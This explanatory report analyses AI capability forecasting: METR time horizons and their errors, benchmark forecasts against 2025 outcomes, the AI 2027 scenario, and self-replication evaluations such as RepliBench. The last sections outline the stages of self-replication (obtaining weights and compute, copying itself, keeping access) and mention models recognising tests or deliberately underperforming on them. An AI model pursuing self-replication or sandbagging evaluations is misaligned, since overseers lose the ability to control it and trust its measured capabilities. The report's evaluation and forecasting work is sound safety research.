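Of the 558 human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, 272 failed, and METR leaves these out when it calculates how long a task takes. Kwa and colleagues explain that they would need many more attempts to estimate how the chance of success grows with time, and that people often failed for reasons that don't apply to models. Some lacked the right expertise, and others gave up early because the payment scheme made it more profitable to move on to another task.

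Leaving out failed attempts probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who finished were likely the fast ones. This would make METR's horizons too low. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and are less confident about the longest tasks, on which often fewer than half the attempts succeeded. They also applied their method to the people, whom METR had paid to spend up to eight hours on a task, and found a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half. They think this figure is artificially low, so a two-hour horizon doesn't by itself show that a model is better than the experts.

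The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), treating the human times as uncertain and carrying that uncertainty through to the horizons. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were systematically too fast or too slow, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

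The doubling time is so robust because it is unaffected by an error that scales every human time by the same factor. If every human time were half what it should be, every horizon would also be half its true value, but the horizons would take just as long to double.

Errors that depend on task length don't cancel. Suppose METR's times are correct for short tasks but only half the true value for long ones. Between one minute and 16 hours, METR would then count 9.9 doublings when the true number is 10.9, and the real doubling time would be 9% shorter than the measured one. Kwa makes much the same argument in his note for METR, where he says the wide range of task lengths protects the long-run trend.

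The recent trend is much more sensitive to the same error. Going from 2 hours to 16 hours takes only three doublings, and the error would turn them into four, making the real doubling time 25% shorter. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the long tasks look too short. Testing this would require data that METR has not published.

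This kind of error occurred with SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of real programming problems. Its annotators estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had a few hours' familiarity with the code. Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons from these estimates and found a doubling time of about 70 days for recent models, about half the 143 days that METR's own tasks gave for 2024 models. When METR timed people on four problems estimated to take under 15 minutes, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The estimates were too low for easy problems and about right for harder ones, which made weak models look weaker and progress look faster.

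### Equal ratios, unequal steps

On METR's chart, the distance from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is the same as from 30 minutes to five hours. These are equal steps in ability only if a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating the shape of the relationship from the models' results instead of assuming a straight line.

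Across the whole suite, human time predicts difficulty well, and the relationship is close to a straight line. But between 2 and 30 minutes it is almost flat, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. A model whose horizon rose from 3 to 30 minutes therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rose from 30 minutes to five hours.

Nguyen and Fithian checked their version by fitting it to four-fifths of the task families at a time and predicting results on the rest. It scored better than the straight-line method on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models.

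One possible cause of the flat stretch is the time people spend getting started. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Much of the difference between a 3-minute and a 12-minute task could then be reading time, which adds almost no difficulty for a language model. It is unclear from METR's data whether this is the explanation.

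The flat stretch also makes it risky to infer human times from model results. Because human baselines are expensive, a designer might instead estimate how difficult a new task is for AI and read the matching human time off the curve. For a task in the flat stretch, that time could be anywhere between 2 and 30 minutes.

None of this undermines the growth in METR's chart, which Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore record ability well but give slightly wrong times.

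The unit matters more for a forecast, because a threshold set at a month of work lies beyond the tasks for which anyone has checked how difficulty rises with length. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there is no reason to expect the straight-line relationship to hold for longer tasks. If difficulty next levels off between 40 and 160 hours, models will cross that range quickly, and the chart will show a burst of progress that reflects little gain in ability. If difficulty instead rises steeply over that range, the chart will show a slowdown even if ability keeps improving at the same rate.

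### Whose hours, and what kind of work

The people METR timed were new to each project. On problems in METR's own software, contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than staff, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the staff's. In one case, models failed all 30 attempts at a task that took METR's staff less than five minutes, adding simple comments to ten files. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a new contractor than by an experienced employee.

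METR's tasks are also less messy than most work. They come with clear instructions and a fixed scoring rule, and nobody else changes anything while the agent is working. To test how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a mistake is irreversible or whether a limited resource can run out. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

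Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. But models improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. This suggests that messiness lowers success rates without changing how fast they improve, at least for messiness scores up to 8. These tasks can't establish whether the same is true at a score of 12.

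A later METR study applied the method to other fields. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons on computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. METR found similar exponential growth across fields, despite these differences in length. Kwa adds that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

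For some kinds of work, human time hardly predicts whether models succeed, so a time horizon means little. METR found this with questions about videos. Nguyen and Fithian note that Mertens and colleagues found a weak relationship between human time and success across a broad range of economically useful tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and whether models could do it. Price should be a reasonable proxy for an engineer's hours, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why there was no correlation.

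### What each error costs in months

The table converts the differences above into months by multiplying the number of doublings in each factor by the doubling time. This assumes that horizons keep growing at the same rate in every case.

| Source of the difference | Factor | Months, if horizons double every 7 months | Months, if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average instead of geometric mean | about 1.25 | 2 | 1 |
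| Counting failed human attempts | 1.28 to 1.47 | 2 to 4 | 1 to 2 |
| People systematically too fast or too slow | 2.3 | 8 | 4 |
| Top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 instead of the central estimate | 5.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Newcomers instead of experienced staff | 5 to 18 | 16 to 29 | 8 to 15 |
| Visual computer use instead of software | 40 to 100 | 37 to 47 | 19 to 24 |

The choices that statisticians argue about, in the first two rows, shift the forecast date by a few months at most. The choice of work and workers shifts it by years at the slower growth rate. Faster growth shrinks all of these errors, so at the current pace a forecaster can be quite wrong about the level of the time horizon without missing the date by much. Faster growth doesn't shrink an error in the growth rate itself, or help with kinds of work where human time doesn't predict success.

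### What the chart can support

The chart became well known outside the field. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticises how researchers, engineers and businesspeople share it with the implication that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR also rejects that reading. It says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs, because the horizon reflects a newcomer's work, the tasks are mostly software, and most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

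In a note for METR, Kwa writes that people overstate the precision of the horizons. He adds that a horizon of several hours doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks to an agent, since some work is only worth automating at 98% reliability or more. He still stands by the long-run growth rate, which seems right for software tasks because the doubling time changed little in the reanalyses. But a reliable growth rate on tidy software tasks doesn't show how much of an office job an agent can do, so it answers only part of the criticism.

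Using time horizons to forecast dangerous capabilities also requires deciding which horizon would be dangerous, because companies don't write their thresholds in hours. Kwa and colleagues used one month of work, or 167 hours, for their forecast. They reasoned that new employees start to be useful after about a month, and that a system at this level could write large applications or make scientific discoveries. They could not rule out that it would also be capable of catastrophic harm, even at 50% reliability. These are reasons to take the level seriously, but they offered no measurement linking it to any particular kind of harm.

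The right horizon would depend on the threat. For a cyber attacker who can retry, it may be the horizon at 50% or even 20% success. A horizon measured on software tasks is a poor guide to physical laboratory work at any success rate.

It is unclear what a time horizon of months or years would mean. People who spend three years on a project talk to colleagues and get feedback from a manager. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon would need the same feedback or could do the whole job alone. He concludes that the question has no right answer, because the tasks behind his estimates involve no interaction with people.

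## Forecasts of benchmark scores and how they turned out

A forecast of a benchmark score is easy to check because it includes a specific score and date. Several groups published such forecasts in early 2025, and most of the dates they covered have passed.

### From release date to benchmark score

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted the best agents' scores on three benchmarks in January 2026. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems, Cybench has tasks from professional hacking competitions, and RE-Bench has the seven machine-learning problems that METR also uses. The only input to the forecasts was a model's release date, because most leading developers no longer publish how much computing power they use for training.

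The method uses the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena as an intermediate measure of general ability. On this website, people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. Under the standard Elo formula, people should prefer a model with a 100-point lead about 64% of the time.

1. Date to rating. They fitted a straight line to the ratings of frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model, against their release dates.

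2. Rating to score. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve like the one in item response theory to the results of all the models they had, including weak ones.

3. Forecast. They extended the line to January 2026 and read the matching score off the curve.

They compared this method with five others in a back-test on 38 models and six benchmarks, including GPQA. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted the scores of each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. For frontier models, predicting a rating from the release date and then a score from the rating gave a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting the score directly from the date. Using a combined benchmark score instead of the rating did slightly better, at 8.2 points, but many leading models lacked the results this method requires.

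The real forecast was harder than the back-test. It looked almost a year ahead, to January 2026, while some of the test windows covered only two months. It was also about agents, while the back-test used question-answering benchmarks.

Scores depended heavily on elicitation. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet using a simple scaffold with three tools and a limit of 50 messages, while the best public scaffold got 62% from the same model. They therefore forecast January 2026 scores of 54% for agents with little elicitation and 87% for the state of the art. They expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026 and the simple ones to reach it in January 2028, so the difference in set-up was equivalent to almost two years of progress in models.

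### Scores at the end of 2025

In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025 with the median forecasts of 421 people. The forecasts came from a survey run by the AI Digest, an online publication.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 | Survey median, for the end of 2025 | Best score, end of 2025 |
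|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | no forecast | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | no forecast | 40% | 40.7% |

These results can't test the 54% forecast, because they come from much stronger set-ups than the simple scaffold. The RE-Bench comparison is also uneven, because Pimpale and colleagues based their forecast on runs with little elicitation and the final score covers only five of the seven problems.

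In their method, the log odds of a score rise by the same amount every month, so a miss in points can be converted into months. The forecast for the best agents on Cybench rose from 66% in January 2026 to 90% in December, which means the log odds rose from 0.66 to 2.20, or by 0.14 a month. The actual score of 82% has log odds of 1.52, which is 0.86 above the January forecast, so Cybench was roughly six months ahead. By the same calculation, RE-Bench was about 17 months ahead and SWE-bench Verified about three months behind.

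Epoch AI suggests that many survey participants underestimated Cybench scores because they did not extrapolate the trend and because they expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test. But Pimpale and colleagues did extrapolate, and still missed by 16 points. They had warned of two problems that may explain the miss. Other researchers had made little effort to elicit good results on Cybench, so later scores could rise as scaffolds improved. Almost all their data also predated reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Chance may also have contributed, since Cybench has only 40 tasks and the miss amounts to six or seven of them.

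### When the benchmark has a ceiling

SWE-bench Verified is the one benchmark on which both forecasts were too high. Its ceiling, the score a perfect system would get, may be part of the reason. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a ceiling of 100%. Epoch AI cites analyses that suggest 5 to 10% of the problems are faulty, and reports that all the models it has run have together solved 87% of the problems. The survey's median forecast was slightly above 87%.

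Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems explain the shortfall, because a model could still score 90% or more despite them. But faulty problems lower a model's score even when it is below the maximum possible. If a model solves 87% of the sound problems and 7% of all problems are impossible, its score is 0.87 × 0.93, or 81%. However, the same faulty problems also lowered the older scores used to make the forecast, so they may not explain the shortfall.

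A forecaster who mistakes a benchmark's ceiling for a slowdown in AI progress will underestimate progress elsewhere. Scores on two other benchmarks, Cybench and OSWorld, beat the forecasts in the same months, so progress in general was probably not slower than expected.

RE-Bench also has a ceiling, though it is above human level. Pimpale and colleagues put it at 1.67, and Epoch AI gets 1.82 by averaging the estimated best possible result on each problem. Some survey participants predicted even higher scores, apparently without considering whether they were possible.

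### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) points out that the chapter on mid-2025 made only two numerical predictions. The chapter predicted that the best agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld, where OpenAI's Operator had scored 38%.

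The first of these numbers, 85%, was clearly too high. The forecasters' own review, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%. The forecast had started from 72%, so models gained 2.5 of the 13 points expected. The best score was still below 85% at the end of the year.

Whether the OSWorld prediction came true depends on which version of the benchmark and how many attempts are allowed. *Checking in on AI-2027* argues that it came true in September, only weeks late. The agent that passed the predicted score made ten attempts with GPT-5 and chose among them, and it was tested on OSWorld-Verified, a successor to the version in the forecast. A forecast that doesn't specify the version and the number of attempts leaves room for this kind of disagreement.

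The forecasters also calculated how fast real progress was as a share of the scenario's pace. Averaged over categories, it was about 65%. Averaged over the 15 individual predictions, it was 75%, but seven of those were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The group had by then dropped old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the old and new estimates are not directly comparable. The group uses these estimates to forecast dates. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would be able to replace a leading company's human programmers in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

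One forecast appeared wrong because its chart was drawn incorrectly. A commenter on tdo's post about GPT-5 noted that the scenario's chart of time horizons showed four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes, so the chart required more than three doublings in under five months. The AI Futures Project later found that the chart's line did not match its forecasting model. Real progress was 0.66 times as fast as the line on the chart, but 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the model.

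### A forecast that looked too low within weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, predicted METR's longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at 4 hours 49 minutes. The horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent growth might have been faster. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40 hours.

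METR then measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. One more doubling in the remaining ten months would reach 24 hours. In March, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. That would take three doublings, or one every 3.3 months.

It is hard to tell how much of her error came from the trend and how much from the starting value. An increase in time horizon from 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in two and a half months implies a doubling time of 1.9 months. But METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was very uncertain. If that model's true horizon was eight hours, well inside the 95% interval, the same result for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to other recent estimates.

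Extrapolating the most recent trend would still have given too low a forecast. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that horizons had doubled every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024. Extending the 135-day rate for six months from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes gives just under six hours for February 2026. That is half of what METR measured for Opus 4.6, though still within the measurement's interval, which starts at 5.3 hours. Greenblatt had earlier thought that a horizon of eight hours might be possible by August 2025, which turned out to be far too high.

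The final result for 2026 may never be precise, because METR's old suite can't measure such long time horizons and the new one has different tasks. The best models' reported time horizon in November was one working week. If that means 40 hours, it equals Cotra's 80th percentile from January and is less than half of her guess from March. By November, Cotra had moved on from time horizons to evidence from inside companies, as she explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

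### Dating a one-month horizon

METR's 2025 paper extended its trend to tasks that take a person a month, or 167 hours of work. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives the forecast as a range from 2027 to 2031. The calculation is easy to redo from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025:

months to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold / starting horizon)

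Reaching the 167-hour threshold from 4 hours 49 minutes takes log₂(167/4.82) = 5.1 doublings. The table shows the same calculation for both ends of the 95% interval.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour 49 minutes | 6.5 | 46 months (September 2029) | 23 months (October 2027) |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 5.1 | 36 months (November 2028) | 18 months (May 2027) |
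| 20 hours 25 minutes | 3.0 | 21 months (August 2027) | 11 months (October 2026) |

At the central starting value, the date moves by about 17 months depending on whether growth continues at the long-run or the recent doubling time. At the recent doubling time, varying the starting value spreads the dates over a year. Measurement error in the doubling time matters much less. A 10% change, the upper limit in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, would move the 18-month date by less than two months.

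Adding tasks can reduce the error in the starting value. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, this reduction moves the earliest plausible date about three months closer to the central one. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks, so the interval doesn't include all of the remaining error.

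The earliest date in the table has passed, apparently without any model reaching a one-month (167-hour) horizon. If the best models did have a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, they were about two doublings short of that. They would then reach it in mid-2027 at the recent rate, or in early 2028 at the long-run rate. Both dates fall early in the 2025 paper's range.

### Whether doublings get faster

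All these dates assume that each doubling takes as long as the last. METR found that this exponential trend fits data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. METR also sees no evidence of a slowdown that would justify a curve that levels off.

The AI Futures Project expects growth to be superexponential, with later doublings taking less time than earlier ones. One argument for this view is that long projects can be split up. Cotra suggests that most software projects that take many months consist of tasks that take a few weeks. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of them, with some managing the others, might complete projects of almost any length. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

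Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that horizons at 50% reliability are already growing superexponentially on software tasks that an agent can check for itself. On these tasks, the agent can write tests, find its mistakes and keep improving the result, so an early error rarely ruins a long job. This reasoning applies much less to work where agents cannot easily recognise their own errors.

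A critic on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that every AI system is finite and will always have a finite horizon. This is a good objection to a curve that reaches infinity, but it doesn't rule out several years of accelerating growth before some limit applies.

The dispute matters more for distant thresholds. Suppose the first doubling from 4 hours 49 minutes takes 3.6 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

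| Threshold, in one person's working time | Each doubling 10% shorter | All doublings equal | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 15 months | 18 months | 23 months |
| One year | 22 months | 31 months | 46 months |
| Ten years | 26 months | 43 months | 77 months |

The difference between the extremes is eight months for a month of work and more than four years for ten years of work. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 3.6/(1 − 0.9), or 36 months.

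The AI Futures Project's model uses a parameter of this kind to forecast when the "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to code. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa notes that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters, and he thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to determine the value of this one.

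The horizon that an automated coder would need is also a matter of judgement. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, cut his estimate of that horizon from three years to one after seeing Opus 4.6. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time of four months (previously 5.5). Together with other changes, these revisions moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

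### Forecasts without time horizons

Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that the share of AI research that AI can do follows an S-curve as computing power and algorithms improve, and that people remain the bottleneck on the rest. If AI can do a share f of the work, people do research 1/(1 − f) times as fast, so automating half the work doubles their speed. The median run reaches 99% automation in 2032. Kwa calls his parameter values educated guesses and says a back-test is probably not feasible, because AI did little of this work before 2025.

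In August 2026, the AI Futures Project also reduced its reliance on time horizons. Its preferred method now starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would provide an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

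This makes the threshold easier to place, but the starting value is very uncertain. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for present uplift is 1.04. Starting there, uplift minus one has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes 8.9 doublings, or 44 months. Kokotajlo has some confidence in his forecast because time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave him similar dates. These checks are not fully independent, since he chose the parameters for all three. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing them, but concedes that it may have favoured its existing views.

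### Evidence of a break in the trend

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures: METR's time horizon, Epoch AI's own capability index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted the next six months. They then added one observation at a time and repeated the test.

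Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fitted these measures best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best. WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have been training for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect.

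This is good evidence against extending the old seven-month doubling time unchanged, but it doesn't settle whether growth is superexponential. Two straight lines describe a single change in pace followed by steady progress, while a superexponential curve implies that progress will keep getting faster. Epoch AI found that several superexponential curves predicted the data nearly as well. The models could still give very different dates for a threshold a few years away.

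Whether growth counts as accelerating also depends on the unit. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by more hours with each doubling, but on a logarithmic scale it rises in a straight line. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available measure of AI ability has units of constant size, so apparent big leaps or slowdowns may come from the measure rather than the ability. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data is one such distortion, but it can't explain the fast growth since o3, because the record horizons since then have all been well above 30 minutes.

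The acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of tasks. The three measures that show it consist largely of programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and developers can use those checks to train models. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without easy checks. Forecasters who apply the faster rate to laboratory work or to long attacks on a defended network are assuming that progress on those tasks sped up just as much.

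### Forecasts of risk levels

The AI Digest also asked its 421 participants about OpenAI's risk levels, which are closer to dangerous-capability thresholds than any benchmark score. The median participant gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity level from low to medium in 2025 and a 65% chance of the same change for model autonomy, and both happened. The median participant gave a 30% chance of a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which also happened.

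Three outcomes are too few to judge whether these probabilities were reasonable. Participants also had to predict how OpenAI would judge its own models, and some thought it would have reasons to report low levels. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

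## Self-replication tests and early-warning thresholds at Google DeepMind

Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels depended on how the company would judge its own models. Forecasters can avoid that problem by predicting when a model will pass a specific test of a dangerous capability. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made an early attempt in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They wrote tests for several such capabilities, tried them on Google's first Gemini models, and had professional forecasters predict when AI systems would pass.

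One group of tests covered self-proliferation, which other researchers call self-replication. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) included a threshold for it, "Autonomy level 1". A model reaches this level if it can acquire resources on its own and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware. The company worried that a lack of money or computers would no longer limit what such a model could do for someone who misused it.

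### Measuring progress before an agent solves anything

A self-replication task has many steps, and an agent that fails at any of them fails the task. A pass-or-fail score can therefore stay at zero through several generations of models and then rise suddenly, leaving forecasters no trend to extrapolate. To learn more from the failures, Phuong and colleagues divided the tasks into milestones, so that an agent could get credit for part of the work, and estimated how much help from a human expert a failing agent would need to finish.

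The bit, a unit from information theory, is a natural measure of this kind of help. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An expert who points out the right move among eight equally likely ones supplies three bits. More generally, if an agent would make the right move with probability p, pointing it out supplies −log₂ p bits. The table applies this to three imaginary agents on a task with five equally hard steps, all of which the agent must get right.

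| | Oldest agent | Middle agent | Newest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting each step right | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of finishing without help | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 412 | 59% |
| Most likely result of ten attempts | 0 successes | 0 successes | 6 successes |
| Help needed to finish | 16.6 bits | 8.7 bits | 0.8 bits |

The first two agents would almost certainly both score zero, although the second needs about eight fewer bits of help and so is much closer to finishing. A forecaster who expected the help needed to fall by the same amount again would have predicted that the third agent would succeed more than half the time.

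There may be several ways to complete a real task, and if the expert insists on a route the agent would not have taken, the estimate of help will be too high. It will be too low if a hint also steers the agent away from later mistakes, because those mistakes are then not counted. The measure also needs an expert's time for every agent, so it costs much more than scoring by a program. The steady fall in the table comes from the numbers chosen for it. An agent might instead improve quickly on four steps and never manage the fifth, for instance because it can't pass an identity check.

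An agent that needs two or three hints may already be useful to an attacker, even though it scores zero on the full task. For example, a criminal who knows how to open a bank account could do that part and leave the rest to the agent.

### Later results on self-replication tests

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published results for later models on the 2024 self-proliferation tasks, so the forecasters' predictions cannot be scored directly. They would be easy to check if someone ran the tasks again on those models.

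Google DeepMind seems to have shifted its attention away from self-replication. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber security; machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation. It also mentions an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Self-replication is not a domain of its own, and the April 2026 version of the framework has no separate level for it. Other tests may still cover some of the underlying skills, but their results would not show whether the forecasts were right.

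The closest successor is RepliBench, a set of 20 self-replication evaluations from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows 11 of them over time. They cover four things that a self-replicating model would have to do:

- obtain a copy of its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- obtain computing power
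- copy itself onto the computers
- keep its access to them

The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that banks and other financial services require.

The best model from early 2023 succeeded in less than 5% of RepliBench attempts, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. In the same institute's software tests, the success rate on tasks that take a person at least an hour rose similarly, from below 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025. RepliBench scores may therefore have risen mainly because agents got better at long computer tasks in general, not because anyone was working on self-replication.

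The best score rose from 5% to 60% over 29 months, an increase of 3.35 in log odds, or about 0.12 a month. If that pace continued, the score would reach 90% around the end of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute says that its report should not be read as a forecast, and this projection should not be treated as a date for self-replication, because the tasks are simplified versions of the real ones and the headline score is an average over separate tasks. A model in the outside world would have to do the real tasks in sequence and without anyone noticing.

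That average combines uneven results. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. If four stages had success rates of 90%, 90%, 40% and 20%, the average would be 60%, but the chance of getting through all four in a row would be only 6.5%. Raising the first two stages to 100% would increase the average to 65% and the chance of completing the sequence to 8%. Raising the last stage from 20% to 40% would also increase the average to 65%, but it would double the chance of completing the sequence. Someone forecasting the danger would therefore do better to track the weakest stage than the average.

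The institute also found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate themselves. RepliBench measures whether a model can do the tasks when asked, which matters if someone might tell it to replicate, but it can't show how likely a model is to start on its own.

No RepliBench results for models released after 2025 appear to be public, so whether scores kept rising at that pace is unknown. Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), gave eight leading models five tasks each and recorded 26 completions out of 40, or 65%. This figure doesn't confirm RepliBench's 60%, because *SOCK* uses different tasks, runs them in a controlled command-line environment, and averages over all eight models, while RepliBench's figure covers only the best two. *SOCK* also found that efficiency affected its results more than raw capability did, and its overall scores ranged from about 8 to 53. Forecasters can't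 use it to extend the RepliBench trend past 2025 or to check the predictions from 2024.

### When an old model gets a higher score

Users can find better ways to run a released model even when its weights don't change, so an evaluation score that was accurate in March may be too low by June.

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold for cyber tasks, changing its command-line tool, its instructions and the structure that helps it through long jobs. The same model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model also needed about 13% as much text as before to reach a 25% success rate.

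If the 10 points took a model from 25% to 35%, the rise would be 0.48 in log odds. That is about four months of progress at RepliBench's pace, which a small team would have matched in two weeks. The comparison is loose because the tests are different. Someone with more time and a narrower goal could probably gain more. The institute thinks it may be underestimating what models can do, because it often can't retrain them for a task, doesn't give them the largest possible computing budget, and doesn't always build a special scaffold.

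If evaluators always fall short by the same amount in eliciting a model's capabilities, every score is too low and the forecast date is too late, although the growth rate may be about right. If they get better at elicitation each year, part of the rise in scores comes from their own improvement, so the fitted trend is steeper than the progress in models and will flatten when better scaffolds have nothing left to add. Rerunning old models with new tools can separate gains in elicitation from gains in the models, but developers withdraw old models and evaluators usually prefer to spend their budgets on new ones.

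Google tries to test each model with the tools and computing budget that people are likely to use with it. Because outsiders may put much more effort into bringing out a dangerous ability than Google puts into testing for one, the company wants its evaluations to err on the side of caution. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try harder than Google. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also devotes a section to the risk that models recognise tests or deliberately underperform on them.

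### Setting off the alarm before the threshold

Developers cannot test a model continuously, so if they test only for the threshold itself, they may learn too late that a model has reached it. Google DeepMind's framework therefore uses early-warning evaluations, which are meant to warn developers while the model is still below the threshold. In the 2024 version, each set of evaluations has a pass mark, chosen so that a model that meets it could reach the threshold before the next round of testing. The distance between the pass mark and the threshold is the safety buffer.

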